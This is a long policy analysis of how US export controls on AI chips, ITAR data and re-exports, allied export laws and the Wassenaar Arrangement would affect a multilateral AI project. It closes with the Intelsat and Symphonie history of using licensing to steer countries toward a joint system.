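The rule can require a licence even if the original sale needed none. Suppose a Swedish operator installs 5,000 H100s for Swedish universities, then agrees a year later to let a Chinese company use 1,000 of them. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within Sweden, so the operator would need an American licence before starting the service, even though no chips had moved. Whoever holds the chips must get the licence, even if someone else imported them. Suppliers who sell chips without a licence must warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one.

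WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by US-headquartered companies. Chips in a data centre inside the United States have not been exported. National Law Review points out that the rule therefore does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre in Virginia.

Foreign data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. Those that continue without a licence may face future export restrictions. According to the Legal 500 article, BIS hasn't explained what happens to operators still waiting for a licence when the 90 days end.

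Some older services may already have breached export controls. In the preamble, BIS claims that the 2023 headquarters test has always applied when a restricted company is the exclusive or main remote user of a data centre (using more than half its computing power). BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claim about earlier deals contestable. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing power, and BIS's earlier advice to cloud companies suggested that the test did not apply.

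The 50 per cent test can also affect data centres below the new threshold. A Chinese company using 400 of a centre's 600 H100s would have access to only about 6.3 million TPP, but it would be the main user. A project with many small sites would have to apply both tests at each one.

#### Five countries and an advantage for American companies

Since November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be used for diversion. When BIS reviews an application, it weighs US security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces its own export controls, and how closely the country works with American officials. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

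The licence requirement does not apply if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian university would need one. Both would still be subject to the separate rule on serving restricted customers.

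The exception would give a multilateral project a reason to let an American company own and operate its site in Malaysia, because a project company headquartered in Geneva would need a licence for the same chips. But an American operator would also have more control over the site, which some members might hope to avoid by building outside the United States.

BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a worse position in its country groups. So even a country that needs no licence has reason to police its data centres.

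The rule also makes it harder for some companies to have their chip designs manufactured abroad. Chip factories may need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips to a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight point out that designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A project developing its own chips would have to consider this when choosing where to base the design company.

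#### The United Arab Emirates

Law firms describe the UAE's treatment differently. Holland & Knight lists the UAE's licence requirement among the new ones, while the Legal 500 article says the rule preserves the favourable treatment the UAE received in July 2026. Both agree on what exporters must do now, and the July rule supports the Legal 500 article's description.

In that rule, BIS (2026) moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5. This would normally have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept it for most UAE recipients, according to Mondaq. The November rule then replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement with a narrower one and listed the UAE separately. The policy stayed largely the same under the new legal text.

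Approved organisations can receive chips without a licence. They include UAE government agencies and eight American technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, received temporary approval. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) reports that this approval will expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. To keep it, the two companies must become "U.S. companies" or apply through BIS's advisory opinion process.

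A similar list could help a multilateral project by letting the United States approve a few laboratories in a country without trusting every company there. But a member with temporary approval would have a weak position in the project, especially if it had to become American to keep that approval. An approved organisation would also still need permission under the new data-centre rule before giving a Chinese customer more than 12 million TPP.

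### A joint data centre with a Chinese member

Suppose the United States, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and China build a joint data centre in Eindhoven with 10,000 H100s. A Dutch company owns and operates it for the project. A laboratory headquartered in Beijing can use 1,000 of the chips, and the other members share the rest.

If China were not involved, the supplier would normally need no licence to send these chips to the Netherlands. The Beijing laboratory would have access to about 15.8 million TPP, well above the threshold. Its share is 10 per cent, so the 50 per cent test doesn't apply, but the data-centre rule does. The supplier would need a licence for all the chips going to the centre, not just the 1,000 for the laboratory. If BIS refused, the Dutch, British and Japanese researchers could lose their chips too. Later deliveries of spare or replacement chips would raise the same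 problem.

If the founders started without China and admitted it after the chips arrived, the Dutch operator would need a licence for the change in use. The 90-day transition would not help, because it covers only services that existed before BIS published the rule. If the supplier knew from the start that China would join, it would need a licence before the first delivery.

A smaller share might avoid the requirement. With only 700 H100s, the laboratory would have access to about 11.1 million TPP. But the operator would also have to count other restricted companies' access, and access to any linked data centres. Reserving 700 particular chips for the laboratory would be safer than letting its work run on any free chip among the 10,000, because BIS might argue that shared use gave the laboratory access to the whole centre. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider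 keeping computing power for restricted customers separate.

Giving China only hosted access to the project's model could still bring the centre under the rule, but it's unclear how to count the computing power behind a model that all the members use at once. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "remote access". A project would want written advice from BIS before relying on a low estimate of China's use.

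The arrangement could also fail if the company that owned the Eindhoven centre were headquartered in Shanghai, because the centre's chips would then need a licence even if nobody in China used them. Chinese membership of the project's board would not automatically trigger the licence requirement, but the supplier would still have to check whether China controlled the company.

Members could instead put the shared computers in Virginia, where the November rule would not restrict the Chinese laboratory's remote use. But the United States would then physically control the chips, and it has other ways to restrict foreign access to a hosted model, as it did with Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

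### Do the chip controls hold?

Even the best public estimates of how many controlled chips enter China illegally are very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied largely on reported deals and other indirect evidence because customs figures do not identify smuggled chips.

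In July 2025, the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew the trade to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's controlled chips reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. At $30,000 to $60,000 each, that would be about 17,000 to 33,000 chips. This is reasonably close to Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024, which is equivalent to 35,000 a quarter. However, the two estimates cover different periods, and both depend on what journalists and researchers were able to discover.

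American prosecutors have proved only a small part of this. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving illegal exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. Earlier that year, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. These cases show that diversion happens and that governments sometimes catch it, but they are little help in estimating the total.

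A disputed case from 2026 is much larger. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and suspicions that some of the chips went to China. At the same range of prices, $12 billion would buy 200,000 to 400,000 chips. If half of them had gone to China, the number would roughly match or exceed Grunewald and Fist's median for all smuggling in 2024. However, Johnson reports only suspicions, and no finding of how many chips, if any, went to China.

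Nvidia reported that the four largest American cloud companies alone bought 1.3 million chips of the H100's generation in 2024, more than nine times the median smuggling estimate for that year. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that year that restrictions on advanced chips were a bigger problem for his company than money. The controls therefore seem to have made it harder for China to match American computing power, without preventing individual Chinese laboratories from assembling large clusters.

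A multilateral project should view its own controls similarly. They could make it expensive for an excluded country to build a rival project of the same size, but members could not safely assume that the country had no advanced chips. The smuggling estimates leave out rented computing power, so they understate what Chinese companies could use before November 2026. It is too early to tell whether the new rule will reduce that use or lead more companies to hide who owns them and give false customer information.

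### Direct sales to China

American policy can allow some advanced chips to be sold to China. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to sell some commercially available AI chips there case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them (BIS, 2026). A chip can qualify if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not.

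BIS requires the buyer to use the chips for non-military purposes and to screen remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment to confirm that the chips match the application. Applicants must also list remote users connected to certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The November rule kept case-by-case review for these less powerful chips, but Congress could still tighten the policy through the annual defence bill.

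Under the two sets of rules, a Chinese member of a joint project would face a stricter licensing test for importing B200s than for using them remotely. If it applied to buy chips for a laboratory in Shanghai, BIS would consider H200s case by case but presume denial for B200s. If the project put the B200s in Eindhoven and gave the same laboratory remote access to 400 of them, BIS would decide case by case. There is a reasonable argument for this difference, because the Dutch operator could end the laboratory's access if China left the project, whereas nobody could easily recover B200s from Shanghai.

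## Re-export rules and the controls of other member countries

The Dutch operator of that Eindhoven centre would need an American licence to let a Chinese member use chips already in the Netherlands. Other American technology stays under US control after export, and some rules cover products a partner has made itself. The partners also have their own export laws, so a single exchange inside a project may need permission from several governments.

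### A model made in Britain

Suppose a laboratory in Bristol trains a model to predict engine faults in military helicopters. Two Americans and a Japanese engineer work with its British staff. They train it on 2,000 H100 chips, which Nvidia designed in California and TSMC manufactured in Taiwan. About 98 per cent of the training data is British. The rest comes from an American engine maker and includes ITAR technical data, which the State Department let the company send to Bristol for work on British military helicopters.

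The Americans are providing a defence service, so they work under an approved technical assistance agreement. The laboratory is not an authorised user under the AUKUS exemption, so it relies on ordinary approvals.

The laboratory now wants to send the weights to a Dutch company that repairs army helicopters.

### ITAR's consent requirement

Section 123.9 of ITAR (eCFR) requires the State Department's written approval before anyone transfers a defence article to a user or destination, or for a use, that the original licence didn't name. If the American data is still controlled inside the model, sending the weights to the Netherlands is a re-export. Letting a British oil company use the model on its own helicopters would be a retransfer, even if the weights never left Bristol.

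The laboratory can apply for this approval itself. A foreign person generally can't receive an ITAR export licence, but can receive permission to re-export or retransfer. The application must include the documents required for an export licence, the original authorisation, a precise description of the item and its value, and details of the new recipient and use. For significant military equipment or classified items, the recipient usually has to sign a certificate promising not to pass them on. When the recipient is a private company, the State Department can ask its government to sign as well. American officials can later check how the recipient is using the item through a monitoring programme called Blue Lantern.

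The State Department can also revoke, suspend or amend an approval without notice for reasons of national security or foreign policy, or when it considers this "otherwise advisable", according to ITAR's general provisions as reproduced in the online law collection Lexaris.

Under the same provisions, a defence article stays under ITAR after someone builds it into a product that is not on the Munitions List. Lawyers often call this the *see-through rule*. If a British company puts an ITAR-controlled American radio in an otherwise civilian drone, it needs American approval to export the drone. It could avoid this by fitting a British radio instead.

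The Bristol laboratory can't easily take the American data out of its weights, and it isn't clear that the weights contain the data in the legal sense. ITAR treats technical data as a defence article but doesn't define when a trained model incorporates its training data. The case for control would be strong if a user could get the model to reproduce the American repair instructions, and much weaker if the model had learned only that worn bearings vibrate, which any engineer knows. The laboratory would struggle to prove that no controlled data could be extracted, so it would probably ask for approval or a formal ruling before sending the weights.

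ITAR has a limited exemption for American components in foreign defence articles. A British manufacturer could deliver an armed drone with an ordinary American radio to the Dutch government without first asking the State Department, provided that the United States had approved the radio's original export without forbidding re-export. The manufacturer would have to notify the department within 30 days. The exemption covers deliveries to NATO, its member governments, and the governments of Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. It excludes significant military equipment, components on the international missile-technology list, and contracts above set values. The exemption wouldn't help the Bristol laboratory, because the Dutch recipient is a private company and training data is probably not a "component".

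### Minimum content and foreign-made products under the EAR

The EAR are more forgiving about small amounts of American content. Under the *de minimis* (minimum-content) rules, a foreign product usually stays outside the EAR if its controlled American content is at or below a set share of its value. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* (2015) apply this test to American parts built into foreign goods, American software bundled with them, and American software or technology mixed with its foreign equivalent. The share is

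value of controlled American content / value of the foreign product.

According to Shipping Solutions, an export-software company, the de minimis threshold is 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Under BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, the manufacturer should first classify each American item, but can skip the calculation if the finished product wouldn't need a licence for the destination.

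Suppose a British company sells a rugged $60,000 computer for running the helicopter model, and $9,000 of its content, or 15 per cent, is controlled American content. The company could sell it to a Brazilian buyer without bringing it under the EAR, but a sale to Iran would be over the limit. If even a $200 part belonged to the "600 series", the Commerce list's entries for less sensitive military items, the EAR would also cover a sale to China, because the threshold for such parts is zero in Country Group D:5. According to BIS's *De minimis U.S. content*, the threshold is also zero for certain powerful computers with American chips when they go to specified destinations.

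A *foreign direct product rule* can cover an item with no American content. According to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the EAR can apply to something made abroad if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a factory or major factory equipment that is itself such a product. Each rule covers only certain products and circumstances. For example, PocketLaw's *Foreign Direct Product (FDP) Rules* shows that the rule for satellite and spacecraft items applies only to destinations in Country Group D:5 and two groups of more heavily sanctioned countries.

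The Bristol laboratory's chips are under the EAR although TSMC made them in Taiwan. But training on American-designed chips is not enough to bring a British model's weights under the EAR. The weights don't contain the chips, so the chips don't count towards their American content. BIS never enforced its January 2025 rule that treated some model weights as foreign direct products, and has since rescinded it.

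| What the British side wants to send | To a Dutch company | To a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | No licence needed because of the destination | Licence needed |
| Rugged computer with 15 per cent controlled American content | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR, unless an exception such as the 600-series rule applies |
| Weights trained on the same chips but without American data | No American licence needed because of the chips | No American licence needed because of the chips |
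| Weights trained partly on ITAR data | State Department approval probably needed | Same, but with a policy of denial |

The table covers only American permission. The Bristol laboratory would need British permission too, because it designed the model for military helicopters.

### Partners' fear of an American veto

The American engine maker supplied about 2 per cent of the data, yet the State Department could block the transfer of the whole model. It might do so for reasons unrelated to helicopters, such as distrust of the Dutch company's other customers or a wish to change the Dutch government's policy on something else. The laboratory would have to train a new model without the American data to avoid needing American consent, and perhaps accept worse results. A project that had used the first model as the base for ten others would have to replace those too.

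In 2005 Spain agreed to sell Venezuela twelve military transport and patrol planes that contained American technology. The United States refused permission to re-export it in January 2006. Spain first said it would replace the American parts, but it abandoned the aircraft sale that October because replacing them would have cost too much. Similarly, a founding member of an AI project could pay for a model and then find that it couldn't share its own version with a neighbouring country.

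Re-export rules can also hurt American companies, since partners who fear a veto may buy elsewhere, as some European satellite makers did. Wolf and Weinstein argue that unilateral American controls over foreign transactions eventually become ineffective and create unnecessary friction with allies. They prefer that allies adopt matching controls.

Other countries have such a veto too. Germany refused for years to let Britain sell Saudi Arabia more Eurofighter Typhoons, which contain German parts, and dropped its objection only in January 2024. But American technology is in far more products, and the EAR can apply even to products with no American parts.

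### The American reason for following technology abroad

A licence for a British laboratory reflects American officials' judgement of that laboratory. If the laboratory could then send the data anywhere, the licence would in effect cover every later recipient, including some the United States would have refused. An exporter in California could also evade a ban on sales to China by selling through a friendly company in a third country.

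*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) describes several cases that support this concern. In one, American intelligence found in 1987 that Japan's Toshiba Machine Company had supplied the Soviet submarine programme with advanced propeller-milling machines, in breach of controls the allies had agreed. The case led Japan to strengthen its law.

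Companies can avoid export controls that stop at the border by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and Japanese companies legally moved production of the chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea, which defeated much of the purpose of the controls.

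American rules haven't stopped every diversion either. TSMC officially stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 to comply with them, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in one of Huawei's AI chips.

The American argument is strongest when the partner receives something dangerous that it couldn't have made itself. It is weaker for the Bristol model if the American data improved its accuracy only slightly and Britain would apply the same safeguards to any onward transfer. BIS already makes some allowance for a partner's own controls. Its special rule on American content in certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips, doesn't apply if the exporting country controls the machines itself. Japan qualified by adding them to its control list in July 2023.

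In December 2024, BIS extended its rules to some chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory sold from South Korea, because it judged that the country lacked equivalent controls. Allen and Goldston report that South Korea could gain an exemption by adopting such controls. The same update covered certain foreign-made equipment containing any American-origin chips. Allen and Goldston read this as including chips made with American machines, and therefore effectively all chips. A partner can keep more control over its own exports only if it first adopts much of American policy.

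### What other members can control

Allen and Goldston compare four kinds of control: lists of items, lists of restricted buyers, controls on particular uses, and controls on services. They find that America's allies can generally control chips and chipmaking equipment that aren't on the multilateral lists, but have much weaker powers over buyers, uses and services. The table adds Britain and some later changes to their March 2025 comparison.

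| | Main export law | National controls on chip technology | Restricted buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU Dual-Use Regulation and Strategic Goods Decree | Chipmaking equipment, in stages since 2023 | No list under export law |
| Germany | EU Dual-Use Regulation and Foreign Trade and Payments Act | Chipmaking equipment, added in July 2024 | No list under export law |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023, with later additions | List focused on weapons of mass destruction |
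| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Power probably available since August 2024, unused by March 2025 | List based on UN sanctions |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | 12 categories of chipmaking equipment for China | Entity list, including Huawei since June 2025 |
| Britain | Export Control Act 2002 | Some chip and quantum technology since April 2024 | No equivalent of the US Entity List |

#### The European Union

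The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 sets common rules, but national governments decide licence applications and investigate breaches. The EU can require licences for an item, but a member country could still approve every application. Article 9 lets governments add items to their own lists for reasons of public security or human rights. A separate annex lists highly sensitive items that need a licence even between EU countries, so a laboratory in Paris may not be able to share freely with one in Munich.

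In November 2025 the EU added quantum computers, advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to its common export control list. Several member governments already controlled some of these items nationally. The addition reduced the differences between members' controls, but Brussels still can't issue or refuse licences.

#### The Netherlands and Germany

The Netherlands has unusual influence because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. The Dutch government used Article 9 to control more chipmaking equipment in 2023. It extended the controls to more lithography machines in September 2024 and to some measuring and testing equipment in April 2025. Officials describe the policy as neutral between countries and decide applications case by case.

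Germany's foreign trade law allows national controls to protect essential security interests, foreign relations or public order. German officials told Allen and Goldston that the controls apply to all countries in principle, although EU members and other allies are effectively exempt from the national ones. Restrictions on a single country would have to take the form of sanctions, and EU sanctions require unanimity. EU law would therefore make it difficult for a project to have every member exclude the same country.

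#### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's law covers goods and technology in separate articles. It lets the government restrict exports that might obstruct international peace and security, even if no multilateral regime lists them. In October 2025 Japan widened its controls on unlisted items that could have conventional military uses. Governments with similar control lists can still make different licensing decisions. When Japan introduced its 2023 controls, the United States usually presumed denial for controlled chip exports to China, but Reuters reported that Japan would not.

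South Korea amended its trade law in August 2024 so that it could follow control lists agreed by smaller groups of countries. It also has a list of "national core technologies", 76 of them in early 2025. Korean companies need government approval to export these technologies, and the government reviews foreign investment in companies that hold them. A Korean chipmaker might need this approval before sharing a production method with a multilateral project, even if ordinary export law allowed the transfer.

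*Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* (Kim, 2026) explains that South Korean law focuses on acts such as providing, sending or teaching technology. It is unclear under that law whether a Korean engineer provides controlled technology when she uses American processors remotely, so American and Korean officials could interpret the same session differently.

Taiwan is not a member of the main multilateral regimes but copies their control lists. When Allen and Goldston wrote, no ally they studied had publicly put Chinese AI or chip companies on a restricted-buyer list as the United States had. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own restricted-buyer list. To protect know-how, Taiwan's security laws also require some engineers in sensitive fields to undergo a strict review before they travel to China.

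#### Britain

After leaving the EU, Britain kept a version of the EU's earlier dual-use rules, and it can add its own controls under the Export Control Act 2002. In April 2024 it extended its controls to more quantum, chip and advanced manufacturing technology. The government can also tell an exporter that it needs a licence for an unlisted item if the item may have a military use in China or another listed country.

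#### Differences that remain

None of the allies that Allen and Goldston studied had an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. None used export controls to stop its citizens from helping to make advanced chips in China, as the United States does. An American engineer might therefore need a licence to give advice that a Dutch colleague could give freely, as long as the advice involved no controlled technology. But if the Dutch colleague learned about controlled technology from the American, she would have to follow American rules before passing on what she learned.

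Delays between announcing controls and putting them into effect can also cause trouble. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but the controls didn't take effect until July and September. Chinese imports of this equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and a *Financial Times* analysis found that most of the imports came from those two countries. Allen and Goldston conclude that weak legal powers can't fully explain allies' slow response, since Japan and the Netherlands eventually acted under existing laws.

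### The Wassenaar Arrangement and smaller groups

The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose lists underlie many of these national laws, began in 1996. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War group in which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries. COCOM members could block one another's proposed sales of controlled goods, but each Wassenaar member makes its own licensing decisions. Wassenaar is also explicitly not directed against any country or group of countries.

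Every member must agree before an item is added to the Wassenaar lists, and there is usually one opportunity a year. Even when it goes well, the process can take up to three years, by which time a new AI model could be obsolete.

Russia is a member, so it can block changes. Wolf and Weinstein cite a meeting in December 2022 at which the group failed to agree on significant proposals from allied countries. They see this as evidence that Russia's membership was harming the group. The European Commission later said that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies.

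Since then, allies have increasingly adopted matching national controls without waiting for Wassenaar, an approach sometimes called "Wassenaar minus one". Wolf and Weinstein propose going further by creating a fifth multilateral regime for a core group of allies. It could target specific countries and cover problems such as civilian technology that strengthens China's military.

Wolf and Weinstein respond to several objections to their proposal for a new regime. Officials already have too much work, but governments could hire more specialists. No country has a clear vision for it, but they think the allies could develop one together, since relatively few countries produce the most important technologies. Members might fear Chinese retaliation, which Wolf and Weinstein accept is a real risk.

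A smaller group can act faster, which would suit an AI project whose founding members already trust one another. But matching control lists wouldn't remove the need for licences between them. The members could all control the same helicopter model and each still require a separate application.

### Three members and three approvals

Suppose the Bristol laboratory sends the helicopter model to a company in Seoul. The company improves it with data from Korean helicopters and sends the new version to the American engine maker. The project's members are Britain, South Korea and the United States, and all three governments support the work.

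Sending the model to Seoul would require a British export licence, because the laboratory designed it for military use. It would probably also require re-export approval from the State Department, because of the American data. South Korea's Defense Acquisition Program Administration, which oversees military items, might then have to approve the export of the improved version to the United States. The work could need three approvals even though the model never left the group.

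If each office took 40 days and the companies applied in sequence, the approvals would take 120 days. If they applied for all three at the start, the wait could be as short as 40 days, but the Korean company might not yet know what its improved version would contain. Refusals could also multiply. If each office independently approved 90 per cent of such requests, all three would approve only about

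0.9³ = 72.9 per cent.

Real decisions wouldn't be independent, because officials in allied governments talk to one another. But the calculation still shows why a project needs something better than a series of mostly reliable approvals, especially if it exchanges new versions every month.

### What a common licence would have to contain

Under *mutual recognition*, each member would accept the others' export approvals. If Britain approved sharing the Bristol model with the Korean company, the United States would accept that decision. Under a *common licence*, the members would agree on one set of permissions before work began, and each government would give them legal effect. Mutual recognition is simpler in theory but requires more trust, because the least careful authority could approve the release of any member's technology.

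In September 2024, BIS introduced a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, a step towards mutual recognition. It lets exporters send certain quantum, chip and advanced manufacturing items without a licence to countries that BIS has found to have equivalent controls on those items. This might suit a project's EAR-controlled technology, but it doesn't cover ITAR data.

A common licence would need to describe the technology broadly enough to cover later versions of a model, but exclude uses the members hadn't accepted. It might allow all new versions of the helicopter model for engine maintenance, but require another decision before anyone adapted the model for targeting. It should also cover the chips and supporting software. ITAR already lets the State Department authorise re-exports of EAR items for use in or with a defence article, so the American part of the licence wouldn't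 necessarily need separate permission from Commerce.

The licence would also have to list approved organisations and sites, and apply one rule to staff with other nationalities. Members would need similar penalties for unauthorised transfers, a shared record of who had received each version, and a duty to report leaks. Without these safeguards, the United States would have little reason to give up its own review.

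For hosted models and shared data centres, the licence could limit computing use as well as access. Kim suggests *compute quotas*, which cap the total computing power a participant can use over a period. Running 100 H100s continuously for two days uses 4,800 chip-hours, while running them for 180 days uses 432,000. Kim accepts that a project's danger also depends on its data, staff and purpose. A quota could limit how much training a member did, but it wouldn't show whether the resulting model was for flood forecasts or missile targeting.

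Onward transfers would be the hardest part to negotiate. The 2019 agreement between France and Germany on arms exports is a useful precedent. For joint programmes, each government agreed not to block the other's exports except in rare cases that affected its direct interests or national security. For many other systems, each agreed not to object if its own companies had supplied less than 20 per cent of the value, with some sensitive items excluded.

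An AI project could use similar rules, but a percentage alone would be a poor test for training data, because ten pages on a missile's guidance system may be far more dangerous than a million routine repair records. The members could list data that always requires the supplier's consent, and require consent for other data only above a minimum threshold. They could also give governments a deadline of, say, 20 days to object, and limit the reasons for objecting.

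Under ITAR's present rules, the State Department could still suspend a common licence without notice. As with hosted access, guaranteeing a notice period or a right to keep using a model during negotiations would probably need an Act of Congress.

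## Withholding technology to steer countries into a joint project

A government can also use its licensing power before a joint project exists, to persuade other countries to join. Under *conditional licensing*, it sells or shares its technology only for uses that support the project. Another country can still build a rival, but doing so without that technology costs more. The United States tried this with communications satellites in the 1960s and has since declassified the main documents.

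Suppose joining a project would bring a country a net benefit of $6 billion. A system of its own would be worth $20 billion and cost $12 billion with imported parts. That leaves $8 billion, so the country builds. If the supplier refuses to sell parts for a rival and the cost rises to $16 billion, only $4 billion is left, and the country does better to join. More generally, it builds its own system if

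*R* − *C* − *d* + *s* > *J*,

where *J* is the net benefit of joining, *R* and *C* are the benefit and cost of its own system with imported technology, and *d* is the extra cost of doing without it. The last term, *s*, is the extra value the country puts on independence once it has seen that a supplier may refuse it. If the refusal made independence worth another $3 billion in the example, the country's own system would be worth $7 billion after costs, and it would build after all. The supplier therefore has to raise *d* without raising *s* by as much, or make joining more attractive.

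### What Intelsat offered its members

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a global satellite system alone. MacAskill and Hadshar explain that the country chose a joint system largely for political reasons. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which planned a system that would mainly have served rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, Comsat, to work with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat, with Comsat as its manager.

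MacAskill and Hadshar report that some European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated for the best terms they could get, including a promise to renegotiate the agreements later.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1 per cent at first, and never below 50.5 per cent | No more than 40 per cent, however much it used the system |
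| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Possible through a set procedure |

Members' votes depended on their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those between Hawaii and the mainland, which increased the American share.

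The United States could not make fourteen kinds of important decision alone, because they needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so with their help the United States could then overrule a united Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

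Where Intelsat spent its money was a more persistent grievance. By the early 1970s, the United States had supplied 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital but received 92 per cent of its spending, because American companies won most of the contracts.

### National Security Action Memorandum 338

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965) set out a policy on foreign satellites that President Johnson approved in September of that year. Under the policy, American agencies could not give help that would significantly encourage other countries to develop their own communications satellite systems. Countries that wanted American help with satellites or rockets had to promise in writing to use it in line with Intelsat's rules.

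Some officials soon worried that the policy was too strict. James Webb, the head of NASA, thought it irritated the Europeans, and a NASA paper warned that Intelsat's main members had to feel like partners and not "puppets". Johnson approved a softer version in July 1967, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967). It let the United States refuse to supply space technology when two conditions held:

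1. The technology was critical to developing a communications satellite capability, in terms of time, quality or cost.
2. Officials had determined that the recipient would use it in a way inconsistent with the single global system set out in the Intelsat agreements. For military satellites, the comparison was with American plans for a shared defence system.

Agencies decided each request separately and could investigate the intended use themselves instead of accepting the applicant's account. The 1967 text said only that the United States "may decline" to help, although MacAskill and Hadshar's timeline describes the 1965 memorandum as a ban on launching non-Intelsat communications satellites.

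| The United States could refuse | The policy did not restrict |
|---|---|
| Complete satellites and rockets, and their components | Ground stations |
| Detailed engineering drawings of them | System concepts and descriptions of spacecraft |
| Production methods, equipment and manufacturing processes | Ordinary scientific and technical publications |
| Launch services | Information owed to Intelsat members under Article 10(f) of the 1964 Special Agreement |

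This division fits the policy's purpose, because a country needed a ground station to use Intelsat but satellites and rockets to compete with it. The Article 10(f) exception also barred the United States from using the policy to withhold information it had already promised to its partners.

The White House relied on existing licensing systems to carry out this policy. The State Department used munitions licences for items on the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department used its own licences for everything else. A president could do something similar with chips today, within the limits of current statutes.

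The memorandum also encouraged selected allies to pay to use the American military satellite system instead of developing their own. But the United States kept the right to build separate satellites for its special needs, so it accepted fewer limits than it asked of others.

### The Symphonie satellites

France and West Germany tested the policy with Symphonie, a pair of experimental communications satellites. They hoped the project would give their companies experience and strengthen Europe's position when Intelsat's members renegotiated the agreements.

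In 1968 Symphonie's directors asked NASA to launch both satellites. That October NASA offered to do so for a fee, if both sides could agree that the project was experimental. Any later operational system would have to follow Intelsat's rules. The directors took this as a refusal to launch European satellites for commercial use, and chose a European rocket, Europa II, even though it looked riskier and more expensive.

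A Europa II launch failed in November 1971, and the Europeans cancelled the rocket in April 1973. The Soviet Union was willing to launch the Symphonie satellites but could not before 1976, so France and West Germany went back to the United States. In June 1974 the two countries confirmed that the satellites were experimental and agreed to accept Intelsat's decisions if they ever put the satellites into operation. American rockets launched them in December 1974 and August 1975.

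Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes the contract as stricter, allowing experimental and humanitarian uses but no commercial ones. Either way, Symphonie did not become the competitor to Intelsat that its supporters had wanted, so the American policy achieved its aim for these two satellites.

### Did the policy lead Europe to build Ariane?

In July 1973 European governments agreed to develop their own rocket, later named Ariane. France and West Germany accepted the final launch terms for Symphonie eleven months later, so those terms cannot have caused the decision. NASA's 1968 reply could have contributed, as could several years of uncertainty about what else the United States would launch.

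The United States had also tried to make cooperation more attractive. In 1969 NASA invited Europe to help develop the Space Shuttle and other new projects, and its administrator, Thomas Paine, hoped Europe would give up its own rocket to pay for this. The Americans wanted Europe to cover at least 10 per cent of the Shuttle's development cost, then estimated at $10 billion. The European negotiators calculated that their $1 billion share was about what their own rocket would cost. They could not afford both, so they asked for a guarantee that the United States would launch their satellites without political conditions.

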